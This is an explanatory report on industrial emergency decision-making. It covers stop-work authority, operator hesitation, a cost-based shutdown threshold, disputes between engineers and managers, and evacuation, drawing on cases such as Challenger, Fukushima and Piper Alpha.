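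Uncertainty over authority also affected smaller decisions. A bridge officer said the master rebuked her for radioing a Mayday call without his authority. At the lifeboats, people shouted for the boats to leave while others were still arriving, and some jumped into the sea. Two lifeboats left without a complete muster. The master and several others still on board launched an inflatable raft, and the last of them jumped. A nearby supply vessel took in 115 survivors. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days.

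In 2013, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) issued revised safety management rules in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. The current text in the eCFR requires an operator to identify one person with "ultimate work authority" over a whole operation, including any drilling rig attached to a platform. Everyone must know who that is at all times, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. In an emergency, this person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

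Everyone on board also has stop-work authority when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and may use it "without fear of reprisal". Anyone who receives a stop notice must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops safely. Work may resume only when the holder of ultimate work authority decides that the danger has passed. These rules would have removed the confusion over who could approve the disconnect, but the bridge crew would still have had to judge how many gas alarms justified stopping the engines.

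### Authority that people did not use

*Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated*, a case on the hydrogen safety website H2tools, describes an unnamed high-hazard plant where written procedures let the operator on duty start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. The training materials repeated this, and operators confirmed in interviews that they had understood it. The case comes from a 2018 book on safety culture by the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

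During a runaway reaction, pressure and temperature rose rapidly, but the operator in the control room did not shut the process down. The process released flammable material, which exploded and injured several people. The operator told investigators that he had not felt comfortable using his authority to order a shutdown and that a supervisor should have been there to make the decision. He said investigators of past incidents had second-guessed people who stopped the process. Earlier incident reports supported his account. They described other actions operators could have taken to bring the process under control and keep it running, and some suggested discipline, although management never imposed any.

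Airline pilots rarely abandon a landing approach when the rules require it. If an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point, airline rules require a go-around, in which the pilots climb away and try again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, which found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Even a trained crew with a clear rule and full authority does not always stop when it should. The 3% figure does not carry over to process plants, where a shutdown costs far more than a go-around and the limits are often less precise.

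These cases help separate four reasons for hesitation. The most obvious is the harm an unnecessary shutdown can do. A shutdown halts production and leads to a risky restart. On the Deepwater Horizon, stopping the engines would have left the rig unable to hold position. A go-around uses only some fuel and a few minutes, so these losses alone can't explain why pilots avoid it.

Fear of blame is a personal reason to hesitate, separate from the shutdown's effects on the site. The operator in the H2tools case faced this fear even though no one had been punished, because an official report describing what he should have done instead would have been unpleasant enough. A needless shutdown is also more likely to draw blame than a decision to continue, which usually goes unnoticed, because everyone can see the shutdown and knows who ordered it.

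The main problem at La Porte was that staff doubted the evidence and had an innocent explanation for each gas alarm. Pilots on an unstable approach have less reason to doubt the evidence, because they can read their speed and height, but they may doubt that the approach will end badly. They have probably seen many untidy approaches end in a normal landing, and each one makes the limit seem more cautious than it needs to be.

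Waiting for a superior can delay a shutdown even when the evidence is good. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon held off the disconnect while they waited for the installation manager, and the operator in the H2tools case wanted a supervisor who was not there. In the North Sea in 1988, other platforms kept feeding the fire at Piper Alpha while at least one manager sought clearance from shore. People who wait may hope that a senior person will have better judgment, or may simply want to share the responsibility. A site can provide that judgment by having an expert on call, but operators will still want to share the responsibility if they expect to face criticism alone.

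People may fail to act even when none of these reasons seems to apply. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of a subway escalator near Boston in February 2026 as his clothing tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. The man died ten days later. When everyone can stop a machine, each person can assume that someone else will. This is a reason to name one operator for each unit, as California does.

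### How likely must a disaster be?

An operator rarely knows whether a disaster is coming, so they need to decide how likely one must be to justify a shutdown. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if the process keeps running, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. The expected loss from continuing is *pL*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*. This simple model leaves out the cost of a stop that prevents a disaster.

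Stopping is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the operator should stop when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a needless shutdown costs $1 million and an explosion would cost $500 million, including whatever value the company places on deaths and injuries. Stopping has the lower expected cost if the chance of an explosion is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. If the operator thinks the chance is 2%, continuing has an expected cost of $10 million and stopping has an expected cost of $980,000. The operator should stop, even though the plant would probably have been fine.

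Of every 50 stops made at a 2% risk, 49 will turn out to be unnecessary. An investigator who reviews each stop separately can nearly always show that the operator could have kept the process running. Operators could therefore learn the wrong lesson from the reports in the H2tools case even if the reports were right about the engineering.

By the same formula, fear of blame raises the level of risk at which an operator will order a shutdown. If an operator regards a disaster as only nine times as bad for them personally as a reprimand for a needless stop, their private threshold is 1/10, or 10%. When the risk is between 0.2% and 10%, the company would be better off with a shutdown, but the operator would rather wait. A dangerous process can stay in that range for a long time before the evidence becomes overwhelming.

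### What the threshold leaves out

The formula does not account for harm caused by the shutdown itself. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train's locomotive by shutting off its fuel, and they switched off its electrical breakers as railway instructions directed. Perez recounts that this left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it rolled downhill into the town as the air leaked away. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

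To include this danger, let *q* be the probability that the shutdown causes an accident with loss *S*. The threshold becomes

(*C* + *qS*) / (*C* + *L*).

With the earlier figures and a $500 million accident, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shutdown itself causes the accident raises the threshold from 0.2% to 0.3%, and a one-in-a-hundred chance raises it to 1.2%. Engineers should estimate this risk in advance, and lower it if they can, because an operator cannot work it out during an emergency.

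A shutdown may also fail to prevent the disaster. If it succeeds with probability *e*, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *eL*), so a stop that works only one time in ten is justified when the risk is about 2% or higher. But a burning rig has little production left to protect, so *C* is close to zero, and even a small chance that the disconnect will work is a good reason to try it at once.

It can be better to check before stopping. Suppose the risk is 1% and a field operator can find out whether the danger is real by watching a gauge for two minutes. Stopping now has an expected cost of $990,000. Waiting costs nothing unless the disaster strikes during those two minutes. If a real disaster has a 5% chance of striking that soon, the expected cost of waiting is 0.01 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $250,000, so checking first is better. Stopping at once becomes the better choice when that chance exceeds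 about 20%. This assumes that the check is perfect and that the operator will stop when the two minutes are up unless the gauge has ruled out the danger.

Finally, the formula deals with only one of the many decisions operators face. A site might get 20 warnings a year, each with a 0.5% chance of leading to an explosion. Ignoring them all would produce an explosion about once every ten years, at an average cost of $50 million a year. Stopping for all of them would cost just under $20 million a year and is the better policy, as long as each restart is safe. Yet if the 0.5% estimate is right, there is about a 61% chance that the crew would make 100 stops in five years without preventing a single explosion.

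A long run of needless stops is poor evidence that the shutdown limit is too strict, though the crew may well take it that way. They may come to ignore the warnings or switch them off, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew did with the automatic general alarm. The remedy is to add a second sensor or a quick test that can tell false alarms from real ones, which reduces needless stops without increasing the risk.

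### Limits, blame and support after a false stop

With fixed trip criteria, the operator does not have to weigh whether to shut down. Engineers decide in advance which temperature, pressure or combination of alarms requires a shutdown, and how long a check may take. The NRC manual describes a similar method for a fault that has not yet reached a limit in the plant's procedures. Operations and engineering staff set interim action levels below that limit and define what the crew will do at each one. At Milford Haven, such a plan could have set a deadline for the crew to either steady the unit or shut it down.

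Written criteria help operators who are unsure whether the evidence justifies a shutdown, and help them defend the decision afterward. But people don't always follow such criteria. Airlines already set fixed limits for landing approaches, yet crews that exceed them continue to land 97% of the time instead of going around. Perez notes that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A process plant can go further and let the safety instrumented system trip the unit at the limit. Operators still need the authority to stop for reasons the engineers didn't list.

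Protection from blame has to cover more than punishment. A ban on reprisals, like the one in the offshore rule, would have done little for the operator in the H2tools case, because the second-guessing in earlier investigation reports had deterred him. H2tools asks how investigators can discuss alternative actions without undermining the authority to stop, but leaves the question open. One answer is to hold two reviews. The first would cover only whether the stop was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time. In the second, engineers could study how the plant might keep running through a similar upset, and add anything useful to the procedures or the control system without assessing the operator's conduct.

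This protection need not cover malicious stops. One British train operator recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in 2018, and people can be fined under railway bylaws for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. A plant has much less need for such a deterrent and can excuse honest mistakes, because its operators are trained and named in the shift log.

Support after a false stop should also address its everyday consequences. If a needless shutdown lowers the shift's production bonus, operators will feel pressure from their colleagues, whatever the policy. Management can leave such stops out of bonus calculations, send extra staff for the restart, and thank the operator in front of the crew. There is little evidence that encouragement works. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the stop buttons. When the same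 escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. That is a single case, and news coverage of the death may have done as much as the campaign.

A site can check whether its operators use their authority to order a shutdown. Flight recorders capture unstable approaches whether or not the pilots go around, so it is possible to calculate the share that end in a go-around, a figure like 3%. Plant control systems also log their readings, so a company can count how many times a process crossed a limit that called for a manual shutdown, and how many of those times the operator ordered one. If the company reviews only the shutdowns, it will find the needless ones but miss the times when someone should have stopped the process but continued without an accident.

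## What happens when engineers, operators and managers disagree?

Operators, engineers and managers each know something about a failing process that the others don't. In the example reactor, the console operator knows that the temperature has risen four degrees in ten minutes and that the cooling valve is responding slowly. The engineer may never have watched the console, but knows the temperature at which a second, hotter reaction starts. The site manager knows what a lost batch costs and who outside the site depends on the plant. The operator is responsible for following the procedures, the engineer for the soundness of the limits, and the manager for the site's results.

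Deciding whether to stop means weighing the cost of a needless shutdown, which managers judge best, against the probability of a disaster, which operators and engineers are better placed to estimate. A manager can reasonably point out that a shutdown is expensive, but it is a problem when a manager who wants to keep running argues instead that the danger is small.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

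The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joint, but cold made them stiff and slow to move into place. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument from testimony.

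Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and jet-black soot had blown past the first seal in both boosters. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, argued that the data did not support the limit. George Hardy, a senior engineering official, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

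The engineers had evidence, but it was incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, could not put a number on the risk. When someone on the call pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. A comparison of all 24 earlier flights would have made his case much stronger. The commission later made that comparison and found seal damage on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

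Thiokol's team asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

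Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues tried to prove that it would not work, and they couldn't. As an invented example, suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of failure between 1% and 30%. The launch is delayed if flying requires proof that the chance is below 1%, but it goes ahead if a delay requires proof that the chance is above 30%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noted that Boisjoly could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

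Mason and Lund remembered a rational discussion that ended in a judgment call, and they considered that call a matter for management. But the managers' case for launching concerned two engineering questions: how much erosion a seal could survive, and whether the second seal would hold if the first failed. Nobody openly argued that avoiding a delay was worth the risk. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied that Marshall had told Thiokol to reconsider.

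After that, the objection went no further. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly believed managers were entitled to decide once they had heard the engineers, and felt he had done all he could. At the launch site, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay, but officials told him it was not his concern. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy called the shuttle program manager about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the seals, which he considered settled at his own level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation.

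### An unfamiliar condition at Longford

Engineers, operators and managers did not argue before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on September 25, 1998. The engineers had moved to Melbourne, about 200 km away, in 1992. *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (Clarke, 2000) reports that they still provided support from there and that each 12-hour shift had one supervisor.

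IChemE's *The Long View on Longford* (2018) describes how pumps tripped and stopped a flow of hot oil, while cold liquids kept running and chilled a heat exchanger. Steel can become brittle when it is very cold. Restoring a lost flow is usually the right response to a tripped pump, but when hot oil returned to this exchanger, the metal cracked and released a cloud of hydrocarbons. The explosions and fire killed two workers and injured eight, and full gas supply to the state of Victoria did not return until October 14.

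*Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) uses testimony to the Royal Commission to examine the information and guidance the crew had. Before 1998, risk engineers had studied at least two scenarios in which cold caused brittle fracture, but they had not involved the operators or told them the results. The plant had no guidance for rewarming equipment after a loss of oil flow. Four weeks before the explosion, the same equipment had become abnormally cold. Nobody investigated, and some supervisors never heard about it. One supervisor did not know the safe temperature range of an important vessel and relied on what he had seen before. The crew thought hydrates, icy plugs that had troubled the plant that June, were part of the problem.

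That morning, the panel operator was also helping test alarms at a pumping station 80 km away and shut down an unrelated unit. He later testified that that shutdown should perhaps have had much lower priority than the upset. No one had clear responsibility for deciding which job came first.

Lloyd's Market Association (2025) lists the engineers' absence among the significant contributors to the loss. The operators had lost easy access to expertise, and the engineers had come to understand the plant less well. The Royal Commission found that Esso's own rules called for a risk assessment before a permanent change of this kind, but that the move went ahead "without any such assessment ever taking place" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 1999).

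Engineers on site might not have prevented the accident, because they would have needed to know about the studies of brittle fracture and to learn of the upset in time. But a crew that thought it recognized the problem had little reason to telephone engineers in Melbourne. An engineer passing through the plant might have noticed ice on a normally hot pipe, even if no operator knew to ask about it.

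Esso tried to blame the panel operator, Jim Ward, for not recognizing the danger, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Workers comment on inquiry into Australian gas explosion* (1999). Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) reported that the Royal Commission held management mainly responsible and pointed to poor training of both operators and supervisors. Moving the engineers had left operators responsible for limits that nobody had explained to them.

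### Seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power used to cool the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day, workers used a fire engine to pump fresh water into the Unit 1 reactor. When the fresh water ran low, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered a switch to seawater, which the president of the plant's owner, TEPCO, had approved. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011) records that an explosion damaged the hoses at 3:36 p.m. and that seawater began to flow at about 7:04 p.m.

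TEPCO executive Ichiro Takekuro was at the prime minister's office, where Prime Minister Naoto Kan was asking whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. Takekuro phoned Yoshida with questions, learned that the injection had already begun, and asked him to stop it until Kan had agreed. TEPCO's headquarters and a vice president elsewhere in the region told Yoshida they saw no alternative to stopping. According to the Japanese government's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, Yoshida took the man in charge of the pumping aside and told him, out of range of the videoconference microphone, to ignore the order he was about to hear. Then he loudly ordered the injection to stop. Water kept flowing, Kan soon approved the injection, and at about 8:20 p.m. Yoshida ordered its "resumption."

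Takekuro and headquarters knew the politics and worried that defying the prime minister would damage cooperation they would need later. They expected only a short pause. Yoshida knew the state of the reactor and was not confident that he could restart the flow. He had the better argument, because a badly overheated core, unlike a strained relationship, could not be repaired. According to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011), some criticized him for acting unilaterally and others credited him with keeping the crisis from getting worse. TEPCO later concluded that headquarters had caused confusion by putting an outsider's opinion ahead of the judgment of the superintendent, who held the authority for emergency measures.

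The deception also left headquarters, the government and most of Yoshida's emergency team believing that no water was going into Unit 1, so anyone planning the next step would have started from a false assumption. If he had refused openly, everyone would have known the facts, but his superiors might have insisted or replaced him.

Early the next morning, the crew of Unit 3 decided, without Yoshida's knowledge, to replace an emergency pump driven by the reactor's steam with a diesel fire pump. The steam-driven pump was running below its designed speed, and the operators feared it would break. The diesel pump could push water in only if they first opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure. Some members of the emergency team agreed to the plan on condition that the valve would open. At 2:42 a.m., the crew stopped the steam-driven pump. The valve's indicator light was on, but the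 valve did not open, probably because the batteries could power the light but not the valve. By 3:44 a.m., the pressure in the reactor was more than six times what the diesel pump could overcome. The crew could not restart the steam-driven pump either. Yoshida found out at 3:55 a.m., 73 minutes after the crew had stopped it.

The Japanese government's investigators thought the emergency team should have prepared another source of water while the first pump was still running. TEPCO defended the crew, arguing that the shift supervisor had the authority to make the switch, that the pump might have failed and released steam, and that the delay in telling Yoshida did not affect the later response.

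A few hours later, Yoshida gave way to an opinion from the prime minister's office. Workers had a seawater line ready for Unit 3 by about 7 a.m., but a TEPCO manager called to say that people at the office favored using fresh water first. Yoshida took this as the prime minister's wish, so he had the workers switch. Fresh water began to flow at 9:25 a.m. and ran out at about 12:20 p.m., and seawater did not start until 1:12 p.m. The change probably did not delay the first water, because the reactor's pressure was too high for the fire engine until about 9:10 a.m. But it led to about 52 minutes without water being injected, and workers had to search for buried water tanks in high radiation.

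### Letting the expert decide

In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that during intense flight operations on a carrier, the sailors with the most relevant skill directed the work, even if they were junior. The usual hierarchy returned when the pace slowed. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this "deference to expertise". It saves the time needed to send a question up the hierarchy and wait for an answer. Spurgin (2013) argues in *Application of Cybernetic Models in the Study of Safety and Economics* that the short time limits of an accident require a different organization from that of an ordinary business.

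These findings are hard to turn into a design. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good safety records, so its observations cannot establish that shifting authority produced those records. Carrier crews also train together constantly and learn who is good at what. A company can write deference to expertise into a manual even if its staff have done neither.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described a deeper conflict between improvisation and central control. The people closest to the trouble need freedom to improvise when parts of a plant interact in unexpected ways, but everyone needs to follow central orders at once when trouble spreads quickly. Perrow thought that no organization could fully meet both needs, and a nuclear plant has both. At Unit 3, command was split because the operators, who knew the most about the failing pump, made the decision,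 while Yoshida was responsible for making sure that other water was available.

Experts may also disagree with each other. During Thiokol's private discussion, Hardy consulted his own advisers at Marshall, and they shared his reading of the data. If NASA had decided to defer to the experts, it would still have had to choose which group of engineers to follow.

Emergency services deal with split command by separating advice from orders. In the Incident Command System, which American fire services developed in the 1970s, technical specialists advise the incident commander. Each person takes orders from only one supervisor, and command changes hands only through an explicit handover. A safety officer may stop an unsafe act without waiting for the commander. In a 2001 study of a fire department that used the system, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts reported that commanders could let people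 with special knowledge direct particular tasks while keeping overall command. Similarly, under the NRC manual, a nuclear plant's shift manager is the emergency director at the start of an emergency, until a designated manager takes over.

A site should state who may overrule the commander and how. At Fukushima, a suitable rule would have let headquarters advise Yoshida or formally replace him, but not cancel a cooling order while leaving him in charge. Anyone who wanted to stop the seawater cooling would then have had to take responsibility for the reactor. The crew also should not switch off the last working source of cooling until the commander has confirmed a replacement source, unless the equipment is about to cause harm.

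### Four arrangements for handling disagreement

An on-shift technical adviser gives operators an engineer's knowledge without requiring them to know whom to call. According to the NRC manual, US nuclear plants created this post after Three Mile Island to give every shift someone with expertise in reactor physics and thermodynamics. The adviser assesses an emergency independently but does not command. The crew's misreading of the pressurizer at Three Mile Island and the accident at Longford both support having an adviser, but neither case measures how well advisers perform. Many plants give the job to a licensed senior operator, who may know the plant better than an outside engineer but may also share the crew's assumptions. The post is also expensive. Longford ran five shift teams, so it would have needed five engineers to fill the post.

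An engineering authority outside the production line is meant to protect technical judgment from schedules and customers. Lund was in charge of engineering at Thiokol, but he was also one of the managers who had to satisfy NASA. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the teleconference. After losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its technical authorities a reporting line and funding separate from the projects they oversee. Challenger is good evidence of the conflict of interest, but not that a separate authority would have made the right decision. Separation can also keep knowledge from operators. At Longford, the risk engineers knew about brittle fracture and the operators did not, so an independent engineer still needs regular contact with the control room.

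Under a third arrangement, anyone may stop work, but only named people may allow it to continue. The offshore rules that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster work this way, and the Berkeley researchers saw a version on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt flight operations. Under similar rules in the NRC manual, operators may trip the reactor without permission, but outside an emergency a supervisor must approve any other action that changes its power, and a second licensed operator should check it. This arrangement requires those who want to continue to show that it is safe, a protection Thiokol's engineers had lost. The evidence for it comes from observation and existing rules, not from controlled comparisons.

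People with the right to stop work can also be pressured to withdraw their objections. Because Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection, the company effectively had a veto, and the argument turned to getting Thiokol to withdraw it. A site can guard against this by requiring new evidence before work continues, along with the agreement of either the person who objected or an independent engineer. The site also has to define "stop". At Fukushima, stopping the seawater injection was the dangerous choice, so the right should cover moving the process toward its safe state, not just halting it.

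Recorded dissent helps when the person making the final decision was not part of the discussion. Thiokol's faxed recommendation to launch carried one manager's signature and did not mention that its engineers still objected. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of them opposed it. Officials have reason to say such things after an accident, but the fax did omit the engineers' objections. NASA's project rules now let a person who disagrees record a formal dissent and have it considered at a higher level.

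Asking for dissent also works better if people have to answer individually. Nobody answered a general question put to the shuttle teleconference, even though at least two engineers had just argued forcefully against the launch. The NRC manual describes briefings for rapidly changing conditions in which the supervisor asks each crew member for input. That takes a minute or two, which a crew may have even during an emergency. A written objection takes longer. The shuttle teleconference ended more than ten hours before the scheduled launch, which was enough time for a page of objections to reach the launch director. An operator facing a runaway reaction has to be able to act first and write down the reasons later.

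## When should people on the site leave, and who stays?

A site can move people away from a failing process before deciding what to do about the process. Many people on site, such as painters, office staff and construction crews, cannot help control it. ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion, fire* reported that about 800 contractors were working on an expansion at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, when a vessel ruptured. Two workers died, and most of the 167 people who reported injuries were contractors.

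The person in charge can send people off the site, muster them at a set point or have them shelter indoors. The right choice depends on the hazard, how far away it is and how much time is left.

### Matching the protection to the hazard

A toxic cloud moves with the wind, so someone who runs out of a building may run into it. A closed building with its ventilation off lets the gas in slowly. If the concentration outside stays constant and the building exchanges its air once an hour, the concentration inside after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*) times the concentration outside, or about 15% of it after ten minutes, 39% after half an hour and 63% after an hour. Sheltering therefore works best against a short release, and people should come out once the cloud has passed, because the air indoors is then worse than the air outside.

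Workers close to a leak usually have to get out of the gas at once, preferably across the wind. They need more than one way out. Hydrogen chloride escaped at a Wacker plant in Tennessee in 2020 while seven contract workers were on the fifth floor of an equipment platform, and one died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that having a single exit made the accident more severe (AIHA, 2023).

People need either distance from an explosion or a building designed to withstand the blast. An ordinary room can be more dangerous than open ground because its walls and ceiling fall on the people inside, and its ventilation may draw in flammable gas. When coke oven gas exploded at U.S. Steel's Clairton works in Pennsylvania in August 2025, the two workers who died were in or near control rooms directly above the gas piping. According to Plant Services' *U.S. Steel reports $52.5 million in property damage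 after fatal explosion*, the occupied buildings stood less than 20 feet above the pipes, and none could withstand an explosion.

In a fire, people should usually leave early, while the route is clear of smoke. Fire-resistant walls protect people for a limited time, so anyone sheltering behind them needs to know how long the walls will last and where to go next.

Radiation differs because the dose builds up with time and walls can reduce it. A worker with an emergency limit of 100 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) can spend two hours in an area where the dose rate is 50 millisieverts an hour. A site can therefore keep a job staffed by rotating people through it, which would not protect them from a vessel about to burst.

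Rescuers use a muster to find out who is missing, so that they do not search a burning unit for someone who has already gone home. A site needs at least two muster points because one downwind of a leak is useless. Counting people does not by itself protect them, and it can take too long. Two of the Deepwater Horizon's lifeboats left without a complete muster.

### How indecision uses up the margin

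Fire engineers compare the time until conditions become deadly with the time people need to reach safety. Suppose the example reactor loses its cooling and bursts 15 minutes later. Twenty maintenance workers nearby have to get 300 meters away. The control room takes two minutes to detect the fault, the shift supervisor takes two to decide, and the warning takes one. The workers need two minutes to put down their tools and five to walk 300 meters at a meter per second. The total is 12 minutes, which leaves three to spare.

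If the supervisor instead takes eight minutes to decide, because an engineer is checking whether the temperature reading is real, the workers start walking at minute 13. When the vessel bursts, they have covered 120 meters and are in the open, still three minutes' walk from safety. With a two-minute decision, they would have reached safety three minutes before the burst.

The delay also changes where the supervisor should send the workers. If a blast-resistant building is 60 meters away, they still have time for the one-minute walk, so they should go there instead of to the distant muster point. The last safe moment to order the longer walk was minute 7, five minutes after the control room detected the fault. Nobody will know exactly when the burst will happen, so the site has to set this deadline beforehand from the shortest credible estimate.

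Moving people should also require less evidence than stopping the process. If clearing 20 workers from an area for an hour costs $5,000, and the site values the harm an explosion would do to them at $50 million, the threshold under the earlier shutdown formula is about a one in 10,000 chance of an explosion, compared with one in 501 for the million-dollar shutdown. A supervisor can therefore clear the area at the first serious doubt and keep investigating the reading, provided the way out is safe.

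A prompt decision to evacuate achieves little if the warning doesn't reach everyone. In April 2019, flammable isobutylene leaked from a broken pipe at the KMCO plant in Crosby, Texas. According to AIHA's *Employer “Did Not Properly Limit” Emergency Response Role of Operations Staff*, nobody activated the plant alarm, though more than 200 people were on site. Most employees heard radio calls, but some contract workers did not. One group learned of the leak only when they saw the vapor, and after the explosion they escaped under a locked gate.

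### Waiting for an order on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. It had 226 people on board on the night of July 6, 1988, when it was destroyed. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) recounts the findings of the public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen. The operator, Occidental, had built the platform for oil and later added gas equipment beside the control room and below the living quarters. The control room had a firewall but no blast wall, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*.

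At about 9:45 p.m., a pump that moved condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, stopped. The crew probably tried to start the standby pump. They didn't know that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not tight. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked out, and at about 10 p.m. it exploded.

The blast threw the men in the control room to the floor and badly damaged the room. It also disabled the radio room, which cut off communication with the neighboring platforms. Occidental routinely kept the fire pumps on manual start to protect divers from the suction, so someone had to reach the pumps to start them. Smoke and flames drove back those who tried, and the platform's own system never put any water on the fire.

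Occidental had planned to evacuate the Piper Alpha platform mainly by helicopter, but within about a minute black smoke covered the landing deck. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation, as far from the fire as they could get, and waited. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* notes that there was no working way to address everyone on the platform, and that nobody ordered an evacuation or made a systematic attempt to lead the men out.

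Some men left without an order. A survivor named Punchard, whose account appears in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, called out that they had to get off. His group threw a rope over the side, and he slid 25 meters to a deck just above the sea, where a small rescue boat picked them up. Others climbed down knotted ropes or jumped, some from the helicopter deck more than 50 meters up. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat or life raft.

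At about 10:20, a high-pressure gas line from the Tartan platform burst and fed the fire with about three tonnes of gas a second. A second gas line burst half an hour later and destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its crew and six men they had just pulled from the water. The line from the Claymore platform burst at about 11:20. By then the structure was collapsing, and the main accommodation block slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Including the two rescuers, 167 people died, 109 of them from inhaling smoke.

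Tartan and Claymore kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha appears not to have closed tightly, so their oil flowed backward onto the burning platform and fed a pool of fire around the gas lines. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil earlier would probably have made a difference, although nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. They also think the platform was doomed once the first gas line burst, so the neighbors had at most 20 minutes to act, without any word from Piper Alpha. If there had been a standing rule to stop exporting as soon as a connected platform caught fire, the managers on Tartan and Claymore would not have had to decide whether to stop.

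According to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Cullen found that far fewer people might have died in the accommodation if someone had told them to escape by any means they could. Leaving was also dangerous. Thirteen people drowned, and we can't tell from survivors' accounts how often a jump succeeded. But waiting made sense only while the accommodation kept out the smoke and rescue remained possible, and helicopter rescue was ruled out almost immediately. People at a muster point need instructions for what to do if no order comes. For example, the most senior person there could take charge and lead the others out after ten minutes, or sooner if smoke gets in.

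Cullen made 106 recommendations. The most important was that each operator should submit a safety case, a detailed assessment of an installation's major hazards and how the company controls them. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Operators also had to provide a means of escape and a temporary safe refuge where people could survive while the crew decided whether to abandon the platform. The government moved offshore safety from its energy department to HSE and introduced rules on emergency shutdown valves. Regulations made in 1992 put some of Cullen's main recommendations into law (HSE, 1995).

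### Six minutes at Monaca

At Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, nobody realized there was a reason to evacuate until a furnace exploded on June 4, 2025. The plant has seven furnaces that turn ethane into ethylene. Furnace 5 had been out of service for cleaning, and two closed valves separated it from the rest of the process, where flammable gas from other furnaces was flowing.

gHale (2026), in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, summarizes CSB's findings. A process control engineer who had never done the job before opened the wrong valve while returning the furnace to service. Three nearly identical valves shared one screen, and their labels differed only in the last digit. Once both isolation valves were open, gas flowed back into the furnace, where pilot flames were burning. It exploded six minutes after the mistaken command. Frazier (2026), in *Inadequate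 safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker*, reported that nobody was injured and that 15 employees evacuated. Firefighting continued until 4 p.m., according to Pennsylvania DEP (2025), the state's environmental agency.

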